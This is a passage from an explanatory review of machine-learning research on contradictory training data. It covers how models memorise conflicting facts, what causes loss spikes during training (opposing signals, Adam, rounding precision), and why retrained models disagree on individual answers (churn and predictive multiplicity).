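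The researchers trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the mentor's name from the activations. They then removed the information the probes relied on and put the altered activations back into the model. This substantially lowered the probability of memorised wrong answers, but it lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions more. The model evidently used the intermediate step to reach the memorised wrong answers, even though they didn't logically depend on it.

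The memorised answers also relied on many parts of the input. In the addition task, disabling attention heads that read the leading digits of the two numbers badly damaged correct addition but did less harm to memorised answers. Disabling heads that read the second digits harmed memorised answers about as much as disabling the leading-digit heads did, but did little harm to correct addition.

### How small changes store an exception

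To find out what memorisation had changed, Du and colleagues compared the final addition model with a checkpoint from step 1,000, before it had memorised the wrong answers. One example was 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but had a recorded answer of 6108. One neuron was usually active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On this input, its activation fell from 2.07 at the checkpoint to 0.18 in the final model, which weakened the support for a first digit of 7.

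The neuron's response to other sums had become noisier but kept its overall pattern. The researchers call such small, local changes "outlier heuristics".

They then ran the final model with neuron activations from the checkpoint. Doing this in the higher layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the memorised answers but barely affected its answers to new sums. As a control, they inserted activations from an unrelated corrupted sum. Even these had only a mild effect in the lower layers, so the important changes were in the higher layers.

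This helps explain why memorising wrong answers can do little harm. The model keeps the machinery for addition and adjusts its output for particular inputs. A new sum doesn't match those inputs closely enough to trigger the adjustments, so the model adds as before. This may be how benign overfitting happens, though the researchers tested it only with small models and wrong answers in at most 10% of the training examples.

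### When exceptions outnumber the rule

A network can learn a rule even when most of its training examples contradict it, but the rule may not show in its answers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. With up to 80% of the labels wrong, the networks answered new sums poorly. Keeping only the strongest repeating wave in each neuron's weights, a pattern that networks use to solve this task, raised accuracy on new sums to nearly 100%. The discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

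Selecting whole neurons helped much less, so the rule and the exceptions must share many neurons. Separating the rule from the exceptions also required knowing the rule's form in advance, and nobody has a comparable description of most of what a large language model learns.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found something similar in image classifiers trained on partly shuffled labels. Probes on the inner layers often classified new images more accurately than the network itself did. In many cases, editing the final layer's weights gave the network some of this ability without further training.

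Before training, the networks did no better than guessing, but one type of probe on their layers did much better than chance. Some of what a probe finds may therefore come from the probe and the input rather than from anything the network has learned.

### Comparing the two pictures

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a model uses separate components for each fact, while Du and colleagues' results suggest that it builds exceptions on a shared rule. Both could be right, because the tasks differ. In Pham and colleagues' task, nothing about Niels Cavalli makes one invented university a better answer than the other, so neither fact can serve as the basis for the other. In Du and colleagues' task, the rule already produces an answer, and the model can store an exception by changing that answer. A large language model probably contains both arrangements, and its outdated facts might fit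 either one.

Competing answers may also not divide neatly between separate components. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier work on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, in which attention heads that favoured one source could switch to the other after a slight change in the conflict. If the same happens between two memorised facts, a head that supports one university in one prompt may not do so in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that finding an influential component doesn't reveal how it represents or computes the information.

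Disabling each answer's components in turn could help show whether the two answers use separate components or one is an exception built on a rule. If the components are separate, disabling those for either answer should leave the other intact. If one answer is an exception, disabling it should bring back the rule's answer, but disabling the rule should damage both. Pham and colleagues did only half of this test, because they steered answers only from the second biography to the first.

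Damaging part of the network and testing it on other questions would provide further evidence. If that part holds a shared rule, the network should make errors on new inputs that follow the rule, but it should still recall most other facts if the part holds only the memory of one person's university. Checkpoints from training would also help, since the network should learn an exception after the rule it depends on.

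These tests require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their most capable models. They also require questions on which the model is known to hold two answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to find such questions, but it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A list of such questions made for one model may be of little use for another. Of the 1,287 changes of office-holder that caused a conflict in at least one of the four models they tested, only six did so in all four.

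## Do contradictory examples make training itself unstable?

Examples that share a strong feature but have different answers can make a model's predictions swing back and forth during training. There is much less evidence that contradictions cause loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss that can force developers to return to an earlier checkpoint. Experiments on spikes mostly point to rounding errors and to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's weights. Developers have traced some spikes to particular text, but that text was repetitive rather than contradictory.

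### Steps on a curved loss

Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the move is the slope of the loss times a step size, also called the learning rate. Suppose the loss for one weight has the shape of a bowl, and e is the weight's distance from the bottom. The slope equals the curvature of the bowl times e, so one step changes e to

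e × (1 − step size × curvature).

If the product of step size and curvature is 0.5, each step halves the weight's distance from the bottom of the bowl. If the product is 1.9, each step multiplies the distance by −0.9. The weight overshoots to the other side but lands slightly closer to the bottom, so a distance of 1 becomes −0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten steps. If the product is 2.1, the multiplier is −1.1. The weight still changes sides at every step, but the distance grows to 2.6 after ten steps. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so it is then nearly seven times as high as at the start.

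Training on such a bowl is therefore stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. A network's loss curves differently in different directions, and even the highest curvature must stay below this limit. A much smaller step size would be safer but slow. In a direction with a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.01 already covers only 1% of the remaining distance to the bottom per step.

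### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks are trained by gradient descent, the highest curvature tends to rise to about this limit, 2 divided by the step size, and then stay near it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, its curvature would be constant, and the loss would grow without end once that curvature passed the limit. But the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, cite several studies in which the oscillation brought the curvature back down.

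### How disagreement keeps the curvature high

A small example shows how conflicting answers could push a network past the limit. Suppose a model has to tell planes from birds using only one feature, a blue sky, which is equally common behind both. The feature has a value of 10 in every picture, and the model's score, the log-odds of "plane", is 10w, where w is the feature's weight. The best fit is w = 0, which gives both answers a probability of 0.5. At that point, the plane pictures push the weight up as hard as the bird pictures push it down.

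The curvature of the cross-entropy loss here is p(1 − p) times the square of the feature's value, where p is the predicted probability of "plane". At p = 0.5 the curvature is 0.25 × 100, or 25. With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit for stability is 20, so the balance is unstable. If the score starts at 0.1, one step moves it to −0.15 and the next moves it to 0.22.

The swings stop growing when the score reaches about 1.8 in either direction, because the loss's curvature is lower away from even odds. The loss is then about 0.16 on one group of pictures and 1.93 on the other, and the two losses swap at every step.

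If all the pictures with sky showed planes, p would approach 1 during training and the curvature would approach zero, but conflicting labels prevent this. Instability also requires a strong feature. With a value of 1 instead of 10, the curvature would be only 0.25, and the same disagreement would cause no instability at this step size.

### Opposing signals in real networks

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found similar behaviour in real networks. Their term "opposing signals" refers to strong features that occur in two groups of unusual examples and push the weights in opposite directions. For example, wheels and headlights can indicate either a car or a truck.

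They suggest that a network first learns how often pictures with a given feature belong to each class, because this lowers the loss quickly. It settles where the pushes from the two groups balance. As training continues, the network amplifies the signals it uses, including this feature, so a small change in the weights has a larger effect on the output and the curvature rises. Once the curvature passes the limit, the network alternates between giving "plane" too much probability on all pictures with sky and too little.

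These pictures are a small part of the data, so the overall loss hardly changes at first. Eventually the swings become large enough to make the loss spike. The network then either relies less on the feature or moves to a quite different set of weights.

To find the groups, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at every step. After a step, they picked the images whose loss had risen or fallen the most and sorted them into groups by eye. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, and the swings grew and shrank in time with the spikes in overall loss. These images also had much larger gradients and higher curvature than randomly chosen ones.

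They then showed the network a plain block of sky colour at different points in training. Its predictions settled at first and later began to swing towards and away from "plane", consistent with the explanation. The network's internal response to the block rose quickly, then slowly declined as the network began relying on other features. In a second network, trained with a step size small enough to prevent the oscillation, the response kept growing. The swings may therefore help a network stop relying on an easy but unreliable feature.

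Similar pairs appeared in GPT-2's training on web text. After a colon, the next token is often "the" if the sentence continues, but a new line if a list follows. Another pair differed in whether a full stop came before or after a closing quotation mark. Writers use both conventions, and the preceding words often don't show which one a writer follows, so this pair is close to a real contradiction.

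Most of the other pairs are not contradictory. A car and a truck with similar headlights are different pictures with correct labels, and they conflict only for a network that uses only the headlights to classify them. Such pairs are more like the waterbirds photographed on land, which were exceptions to a shortcut, than like two copies of one picture with different labels.

### What remains a conjecture

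Rosenfeld and Risteski proved part of their explanation for a simple two-layer network in which a small share of the inputs has a strong opposing feature. If the feature is strong enough, the curvature first falls and then rises as the network learns the useful features. They saw the later oscillation in simulations but did not prove that it must occur.

"Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization" conjectures that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability. The main evidence is that the groups' losses swing when the overall loss spikes. But the groups were chosen because their losses changed the most. If something else had raised the curvature in some direction, the losses of the examples most sensitive to that direction would still have swung the most. Removing one group of each pair and retraining the network would be a stronger test.

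It is also hard to predict which examples will oppose each other. When the researchers trained a small network to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, two neighbouring groups of points showed the same alternating losses, although the data had no outliers in the usual sense. Which examples act as opposing signals therefore depends on the features inside the network as well as on the data.

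Developers usually calculate each step from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, and most train language models with the optimiser Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With small batches, the paired groups still had unusually variable losses, but the losses didn't alternate at every step or always move in opposite directions. With Adam, ResNet-18 soon reduced its response to the opposing features, and the oscillation ended early. Contradictory examples may therefore disturb training less under Adam, at least in networks like this one.

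### A spike without any training data

Adam can itself cause loss spikes, as Bai and colleagues showed on a problem with no training examples. The loss was half the square of a single weight, so the curvature was 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges to the minimum of this loss with any step size below 2. With Adam, the loss fell steadily for a while and then suddenly jumped, even at learning rates far below 2.

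The cause is the way Adam scales its steps. It divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. Near the bottom of the bowl the gradients become small, so Adam divides by a smaller and smaller number and its effective step size grows. Adam also has momentum, which means that it moves along an average of recent gradients. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, this raises the limit on this bowl from 2 to

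2 × (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 38.

In the experiments, the loss spiked when the effective step size reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, the step size reaches 38 when the average gradient has fallen to about 0.000026.

Once the steps are too long, the gradients grow again, which should make Adam shorten its steps. But at the default setting, its running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, so the average can keep falling for some time while the gradients rise. The loss oscillates as it does at the edge of stability if the effective step size exceeds the limit only briefly, but spikes if it stays above the limit.

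Bai and colleagues report that the same mechanism operates in both small networks and large language models, and that a running average with a shorter memory reduces the spikes. Their one-weight example proves that a spike can occur without conflicting data. In a real run, contradictory examples could still influence when the gradients start to grow, but the one-weight example can't test this.

### Rounding errors

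In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied "time-bomb spikes", their name for failures that begin late in training and don't recover. These failures start with a steady rise or fall in the average logit, which Adam can cause over a long run because it scales each weight's update separately. In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 1 and 0 give two answers probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 1,001 and 1,000.

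However, computers round these numbers. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only multiples of 4. It therefore stores both 1,001 and 1,000 as 1,000, and the two answers become equally likely.

To test whether rounding matters, the researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on far more text than is usual for their size. They varied only the precision of the final layer, which produces the logits. The models failed first at the lowest precision and later at an intermediate one. With 32-bit numbers, all five runs stayed stable to the end, although their logits grew too. Three methods of limiting logit growth also prevented the failures at the intermediate precision. Raising the precision was thus enough to prevent these failures without removing anything from the data.

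### When a particular batch sets off a spike

Chen and colleagues also examined fast spikes, from which the loss recovers. Individual examples played a larger part in these. In a model with 162 million parameters, a few tokens accounted for most of the jump in loss. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the most abnormal losses removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

The worst prediction at the peak of one spike was on a held-out text ending in "The Command", where the next token should have been "ery", to complete "Commandery". The model gave almost all the probability to "ible", and its loss was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss on the same target to 12.7 nats. When two contradictory answers are equally common, a well-fitted model has a loss of only 0.69 nats, so a loss of 610 can't come just from two answers sharing the probability.

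The researchers tried skipping any batch with an unusually high loss and restoring an earlier state of the optimiser, but the loss soon spiked again on other batches. When they added adjustable scaling weights to the network's normalisation layers, which keep its activations in a steady range, all five runs trained smoothly with the same random seeds that had produced fast spikes before. They conclude that instability in the weights and the optimiser's state makes a model vulnerable to spikes, and that a particular batch only triggers them.

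Chen and colleagues caused these spikes by training small models at unusually high learning rates, so large models at ordinary rates may behave differently. But the researchers cite similar evidence from PaLM, a large Google model. Its developers restarted training from a different checkpoint on the batches from around a spike, and the spike didn't recur.

### Repetitive text is not contradictory text

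Developers can sometimes trace a spike to the data. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 12-billion-parameter coding model at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Two spikes at the very start of training came from stretches of data with abnormally little variety, such as sequences that repeated one token 8,192 times. The developers then removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens. Other developers have linked spikes to text that repeats the same few words, though such text doesn't reliably produce a spike.

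These findings don't suggest that contradictions make training unstable, since a sequence that repeats one token thousands of times is about as consistent as text can be. Repetitive and contradictory text may even affect the weights in opposite ways, because thousands of nearly identical predictions in a single step all push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from contradictory examples partly cancel. This might explain why repetition is dangerous early in training, but it is a guess, and Kojic and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

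Repetition can also be harmless. Some long documents in the same training data produced identical chunks, which the preparation software happened to place at the same position in each of 16 portions of the data. This caused 16 brief dips in the loss during each phase of training. The developers left the duplicates in and found no measurable effect on the rest of the run.

### The same text, but different numbers of spikes

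*K2-Horizon* (2026) contains the most detailed public record of loss spikes. It describes a family of six open language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. When a run went wrong, they resumed it from an earlier checkpoint. The table includes only rollbacks of more than 250 steps. Spikes in the discarded steps did not affect the final weights.

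| Model (parameters) | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks | Share of spikes in the first 40% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
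| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller one had 509 spikes, including those in discarded stretches, and the larger one had 105. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 spikes, so the data alone can't explain how often a run spikes. The learning rate alone can't explain it either, because the 3.7-billion and 36-billion models had the same peak rate. Those two models also differed in architecture, since the larger one uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

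The learning rate probably affects when spikes occur. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, was the only one whose learning rate fell during this stage of training, and nearly all its spikes came early. The other models kept their peak rate to the end and continued to spike. The K2 Team suggests that the constant rate is the reason, although the smallest model also trained on much less text.

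In the largest model, rollbacks fell from 13.8 per 100,000 steps in phase 1 to 4.6 in phase 2. The team changed the mixture of training data between the phases, but they also discarded the optimiser's state, so it isn't clear which change helped.

The remedy Bai and colleagues propose for Adam can't prevent all spikes. All the models in *K2-Horizon* used a running average of only about 20 steps, and the largest still had 376 spikes.

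### Replaying a spike

A loss spike in the largest model's first phase shows that the data and the state of the model can both matter. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same step. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

The team then went back further, to step 196,000, and the run passed step 199,538 without a spike. Four later attempts that resumed from step 199,500 also passed it without a spike. But new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000, which got the run past that stretch.

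Training software usually replays the same batches in the same order after a rollback. If it did so here, something in the batches near step 199,538 probably helped cause the spike, since it recurred there so precisely. But the same batches caused no spike after the longer rollback. Small rounding differences can make two replays drift apart, and the replays had about 3,500 steps to drift after the longer rollback, compared with about 40 after the short ones. The model probably reached the same batches with slightly different weights, and the batches no longer destabilized it.

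This agrees with the results from PaLM and from Chen and colleagues, in which a spike needed both a triggering batch and a model in a vulnerable state. *K2-Horizon* doesn't identify any text as the trigger, so the episode gives no reason to blame contradictions in particular.

The models' training data contained many errors. About 10 trillion of their training tokens were synthetic (produced by other models or programs), and the K2 Team didn't check most of these for correctness. They argue that a false statement such as "2 + 2 = 5" adds only one wrong token to a document and amounts to ordinary label noise. The 3.7-billion, 32-billion and 36-billion models trained on such data with at most 13 rollbacks each in 1.1 million steps, so training can be fairly stable even when the data contains many wrong answers. But without a matching run on corrected data, it isn't possible to tell whether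 the errors caused any additional spikes.

Researchers could test this directly by training many matched pairs of models like Pham and colleagues', one with conflicting biographies and one without, at increasing learning rates. They would record the learning rate at which each model's loss first spikes. If contradictions make training unstable, the loss should spike at lower learning rates in the models trained with conflicting biographies. Based on the example of the planes and birds, the difference should be larger when the conflicting examples share a stronger feature.

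## Does instability in training lead to inconsistent answers later?

A training run that goes badly can leave a model less accurate, but there is little evidence that loss spikes make a finished model's answers inconsistent. Even when training goes smoothly, two models trained in the same way on the same data can be equally accurate and still give different answers to many individual questions. Contradictory labels probably add to this disagreement, but the evidence is indirect.

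### Fifty runs of small language models

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same collection of English text, and the random seed determined the initial weights and how the software arranged documents into batches.

The researchers tested each finished model on four benchmarks where all the models did better than guessing. They counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. Only two runs were outliers, both of models with 410 million parameters. They were also the only runs with loss spikes.

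The spikes may not have caused the low scores, since an earlier problem could have caused both. The researchers sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their size and variance. The stable runs went through the states in order, while the two outliers reached one state too early and later fell back to earlier ones. The outliers began to differ from the other runs long before their scores dropped. The states were of little use as an early warning, because they predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

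The runs that went well still disagreed with each other. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, if two models each choose all four options equally often, they would be expected to agree by chance on 25% of questions. If they actually agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5.

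The researchers compared each run with one reference run of the same size. On two sets of science questions, the typical kappa was about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. In the four-option example, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

The early peak in agreement shows that models can agree without being accurate. Around step 1,000, the models were only starting to do better than guessing, and the researchers suspect the models agreed because they all began with the same wrong answers. Accuracy then improved while agreement fell.

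Larger models might agree with each other more often just because they make fewer errors. Suppose two models make unrelated errors, spread evenly over the three wrong options. Their kappa would be about 0.22 if each answered 60% of questions correctly, and about 0.54 if each answered 80% correctly. The value of 0.5 for these small models is therefore a poor guide to how much two retrained versions of a current assistant would disagree.

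### Narrow and wide loss spikes

Developers distinguish narrow loss spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones. *K2-Horizon* describes one of each from its largest model. In the narrow spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for one step, and training continued unaffected. In the wide one, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When that branch of training ended, more than 400 steps after the spike began, the loss was still above normal. The final model came from a branch that restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

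Two teams report that wide spikes can do lasting harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes training models with up to 290 billion parameters. In the team's experience, narrow spikes have little effect on performance, while wide ones can damage both performance and the stability of later training. The K2 Team reached a similar view with an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, described in *K2-V2* (2025). They continued training after narrow spikes but returned to an earlier checkpoint after wide ones, because these had sometimes hurt benchmark results.

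Neither team quantifies the harm. Their precautions also make it hard to measure, because a developer who discards every wide spike has no finished model that went through one.

The Ling Team suggests one way the damage could outlast the spike. Their models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A wide spike can upset the balance between experts, so that some receive too many tokens and others too few, and this imbalance tends to get worse. When a wide spike occurred, the team skipped the update and retried it. If the spike came back, they lowered the learning rate for that step.

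There is better evidence that models recover from narrow spikes. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same collection of text and had between 30 and 403 spikes in their final runs. When the K2 Team divided each model's loss by its own final level, the four curves were nearly identical. If individual spikes had done lasting damage, the curves of the models with many spikes should have had a different shape. But these curves measure average loss, which doesn't show whether a model answers one question consistently.

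### A sudden drop without a spike

A model's answers can also change sharply while its loss looks normal. After their main training, the K2-Horizon models went through mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data. About 20,000 steps into this stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The K2 Team found no corresponding loss spike. At the next checkpoint they tested, both scores were higher than before the drop.

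The largest model had similar brief drops on a reasoning benchmark and a programming benchmark, also without a noticeable change in loss.

*K2-Horizon* doesn't explain these drops. The quick recovery suggests that the small model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. It may, for example, have started writing answers in a form that the scoring software didn't recognise, but this is a guess. The learning rate was still about two-thirds of its peak at that point, so the weights could change a good deal between checkpoints.

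Such a change could easily go unnoticed in the training loss, because each step's loss was an average over about 20 million tokens, while a test score can depend on a few tokens per question. The 28-point fall on MMLU-Pro means that at least 28% of the model's answers changed, with no sign of this in the loss.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different answers. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn at Google because developers regularly replace a model with a slightly better one. Some of the changed answers are improvements, but others are new mistakes.

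Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. In the following example, three models assess four loan applications.

| Application | Correct decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Second | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Third | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
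| Fourth | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

Each model is right on three of the four applications, so all have an accuracy of 75%. Any two models disagree on two applications, so the churn between them is 50%. Researchers call the share of cases on which at least two models disagree the ambiguity of the set. Here it is 75%, because the models all agree only on the first application. Adding a fourth model could raise the ambiguity but not lower it, so ambiguity depends on how many models the researchers train.

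If all three models had made their one mistake on the second application, their accuracy would still have been 75%, but the churn would have been zero. Accuracy only sets an upper limit on churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that the churn between two models can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

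Cormier and colleagues give the example of an old model with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. If the new model keeps all the correct answers and fixes some mistakes, churn (the share of answers that change) is 1%. If the two models never make a mistake on the same case, churn is 19%. At 1% churn, checking ten changed answers is enough to confirm that the new model is better. At 19%, it takes almost 1,000, because new mistakes offset most of the corrections.

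### Attempts to reduce churn

Cormier and colleagues reduced churn by training the new model partly on the old one's predictions. Where the old model had been right, they averaged its prediction with the recorded label, and where it had been wrong, they weakened the recorded label. In tests on three datasets with three kinds of model, churn fell in all nine combinations, by 14% to 46%, and the new model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

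They also proposed a method that deliberately adds contradictions to the training data. It makes two copies of every example, gives them opposite labels and weights the copies partly by the old model's probabilities. If the old model gave "approve" a probability of 80%, the copy labelled "approve" could have a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2. A new model fits this pair best by also giving "approve" a probability of 80%. In early tests, training with the averaged labels was often faster and reduced churn more, so the researchers concentrated on those. But the method shows that contradictory labels needn't make retrained models disagree, because training every version on the same mixture of labels can keep their predictions similar.

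Churn also occurs when the training data stays the same. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) trained the same network five times on the same images and compared every pair of runs. On photographs of house numbers, average accuracy was 86.6% and churn, the share of images on which two runs disagreed, was 14.6%. The second run of a pair gave a different answer for 6% of the images the first had classified correctly and 70% of those it had classified wrongly.

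Bahri and Jiang tested several ways to reduce this churn, including label smoothing, which makes the labels less certain. At the strength that worked best on images of house numbers, the target for the recorded digit fell from 100% to 19%, and the target for each of the other nine digits rose from zero to 9%. Their own version also mixes in the labels of the most similar training images, so correct labels on those images can partly offset an isolated wrong one. A third method, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels.

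| Method | House numbers: accuracy | House numbers: churn | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 14.6% | 89.0% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing | 87.3% | 13.5% | 88.5% | 7.2% |
| Smoothing with similar images | 89.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% | 6.9% |
| Mixup | 89.1% | 9.6% | 89.2% | 6.8% |

On the clothing images, ordinary label smoothing reduced churn by almost two percentage points while accuracy fell slightly, so better accuracy can't explain the improved agreement. The researchers chose each method's settings using its test results, so the gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on new data.

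### Predicting which answers will change

Before updating a model, a developer could look for answers that might change by training several equally good models and noting where they disagree. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, tested whether these are the same answers that change when the data are updated. They used three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. For a small update, they compared a model trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. For a large update, they trained the first model on half the data.

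The table gives their results for standard neural networks. "Overlap" is the share of changed answers that were also ambiguous among the equally good models.

| Dataset | Ambiguity | Churn: small update | Overlap: small update | Churn: large update | Overlap: large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages (HMDA) | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

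If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, the overlap would be about the same as the ambiguity, 2% to 5%. After small updates it was 73% to 85%, which is strong evidence that the same cases tend to be unstable in both ways. After large updates, the method would have missed between about a third and a half of the changed answers.

The mortgage figures for the large update are inconsistent. If 68% of the 4.2% of cases that churned were ambiguous, then at least 2.9% of all cases were ambiguous, but the reported figure is only 2.1%. Perhaps the two measurements came from different sets of runs.

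Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that ambiguity tends to be higher than churn. For standard networks, this held for small updates, but large updates produced more churn than ambiguity in two of the three datasets.

They also tested networks designed to recognise when an input is unlike their training examples. The ambiguity of these networks was higher, at 10% to 14%. Their uncertainty estimates helped to identify which of their own answers would change, but were a poor guide to which would change in a standard network. Fragility therefore depends on the kind of model as well as the case, so labels alone can't fully explain it.

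### One patient, a hundred models

Disagreement between retrained models matters most when a prediction affects one person. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times and compared the risks that the resulting versions predicted for the same patients.

Their first test used simulated patients with five features, three of which affected the outcome. The smallest model was logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, with six weights. The largest was a neural network with 33,841 weights. With 5,000 training cases, every model's average accuracy was between 74.0% and 74.1%, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another.

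Miller and Blume then measured how far each patient's predicted risk varied and how often that variation would change a treatment decision. Their flip rate is the share of all pairs of retrained models that would make different decisions for a patient. If 90 of 100 models recommended treatment and ten didn't, 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs would disagree, a flip rate of about 18%.

A large variation in predicted risk doesn't always change the decision. The simulated task had a decision threshold of about 53%. A patient whose risk varied between 60% and 90% would always be above it, while one whose risk varied only between 51% and 55% could get either decision.

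For the neural networks, changing only the random seed changed the predictions about as much as training on a new sample of patients. Logistic regression was much more stable. In the simulation, the instability was greatest for patients whose true risk was intermediate. Miller and Blume report a similar difference between the two kinds of model on GUSTO-I, a dataset of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack.

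The simulation is also relevant to contradictory labels, although it wasn't designed to study them. Each outcome was a random draw based on the patient's risk, so patients with nearly identical features often had different outcomes. Both kinds of model were trained on these outcomes. But logistic regression, with the penalty on large weights that Miller and Blume used, has only one best solution for a given dataset, and a standard solver will find it whatever the seed. Contradictory outcomes can therefore make retrained models disagree only if the training method can reach different solutions from the same data.

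### Do contradictory labels cause the disagreement?

Contradictory labels should increase churn, because they pull a model's probabilities towards an even split, where a small change in the weights can switch the answer.

Suppose that a model matches the frequencies of its labels, and that random choices in training shift its log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.3. If 20% of the labels for a kind of case are wrong, the log-odds of the right answer are ln 4, or about 1.4, and a shift would almost never be large enough to change which answer the model favours. At 40% wrong labels, the log-odds are only 0.41, and two retrained models would disagree on 16% of such cases. At 45%, they would disagree on 38%.

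In this example, moderate label noise has almost no effect on churn, but noise close to an even split has a large effect. Real networks may behave differently, because they can memorise individual wrong labels instead of matching their frequency. Two runs that memorise the same wrong label might apply it to different areas around that example, and so disagree on new inputs nearby.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Lesia Semenova and colleagues argue that noisier data lead developers to choose simpler kinds of model, and that a larger share of these simple models then perform almost as well as the best one. They also give reasons to expect predictions to vary more among near-best models as label noise increases. However, simpler models may be more stable when retrained, as logistic regression was in Miller and Blume's tests, so noise could either increase or reduce churn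 overall.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (ICLR 2025) reports that models trained on noisy labels can do well on average while exposing individuals to what it calls a lottery of mistakes. It estimates each person's risk of a mistake by training models on many plausible corrected versions of the labels. This shows how a prediction depends on which labels are wrong, but not how much two models would disagree if they were trained on the same wrong labels with different random seeds.

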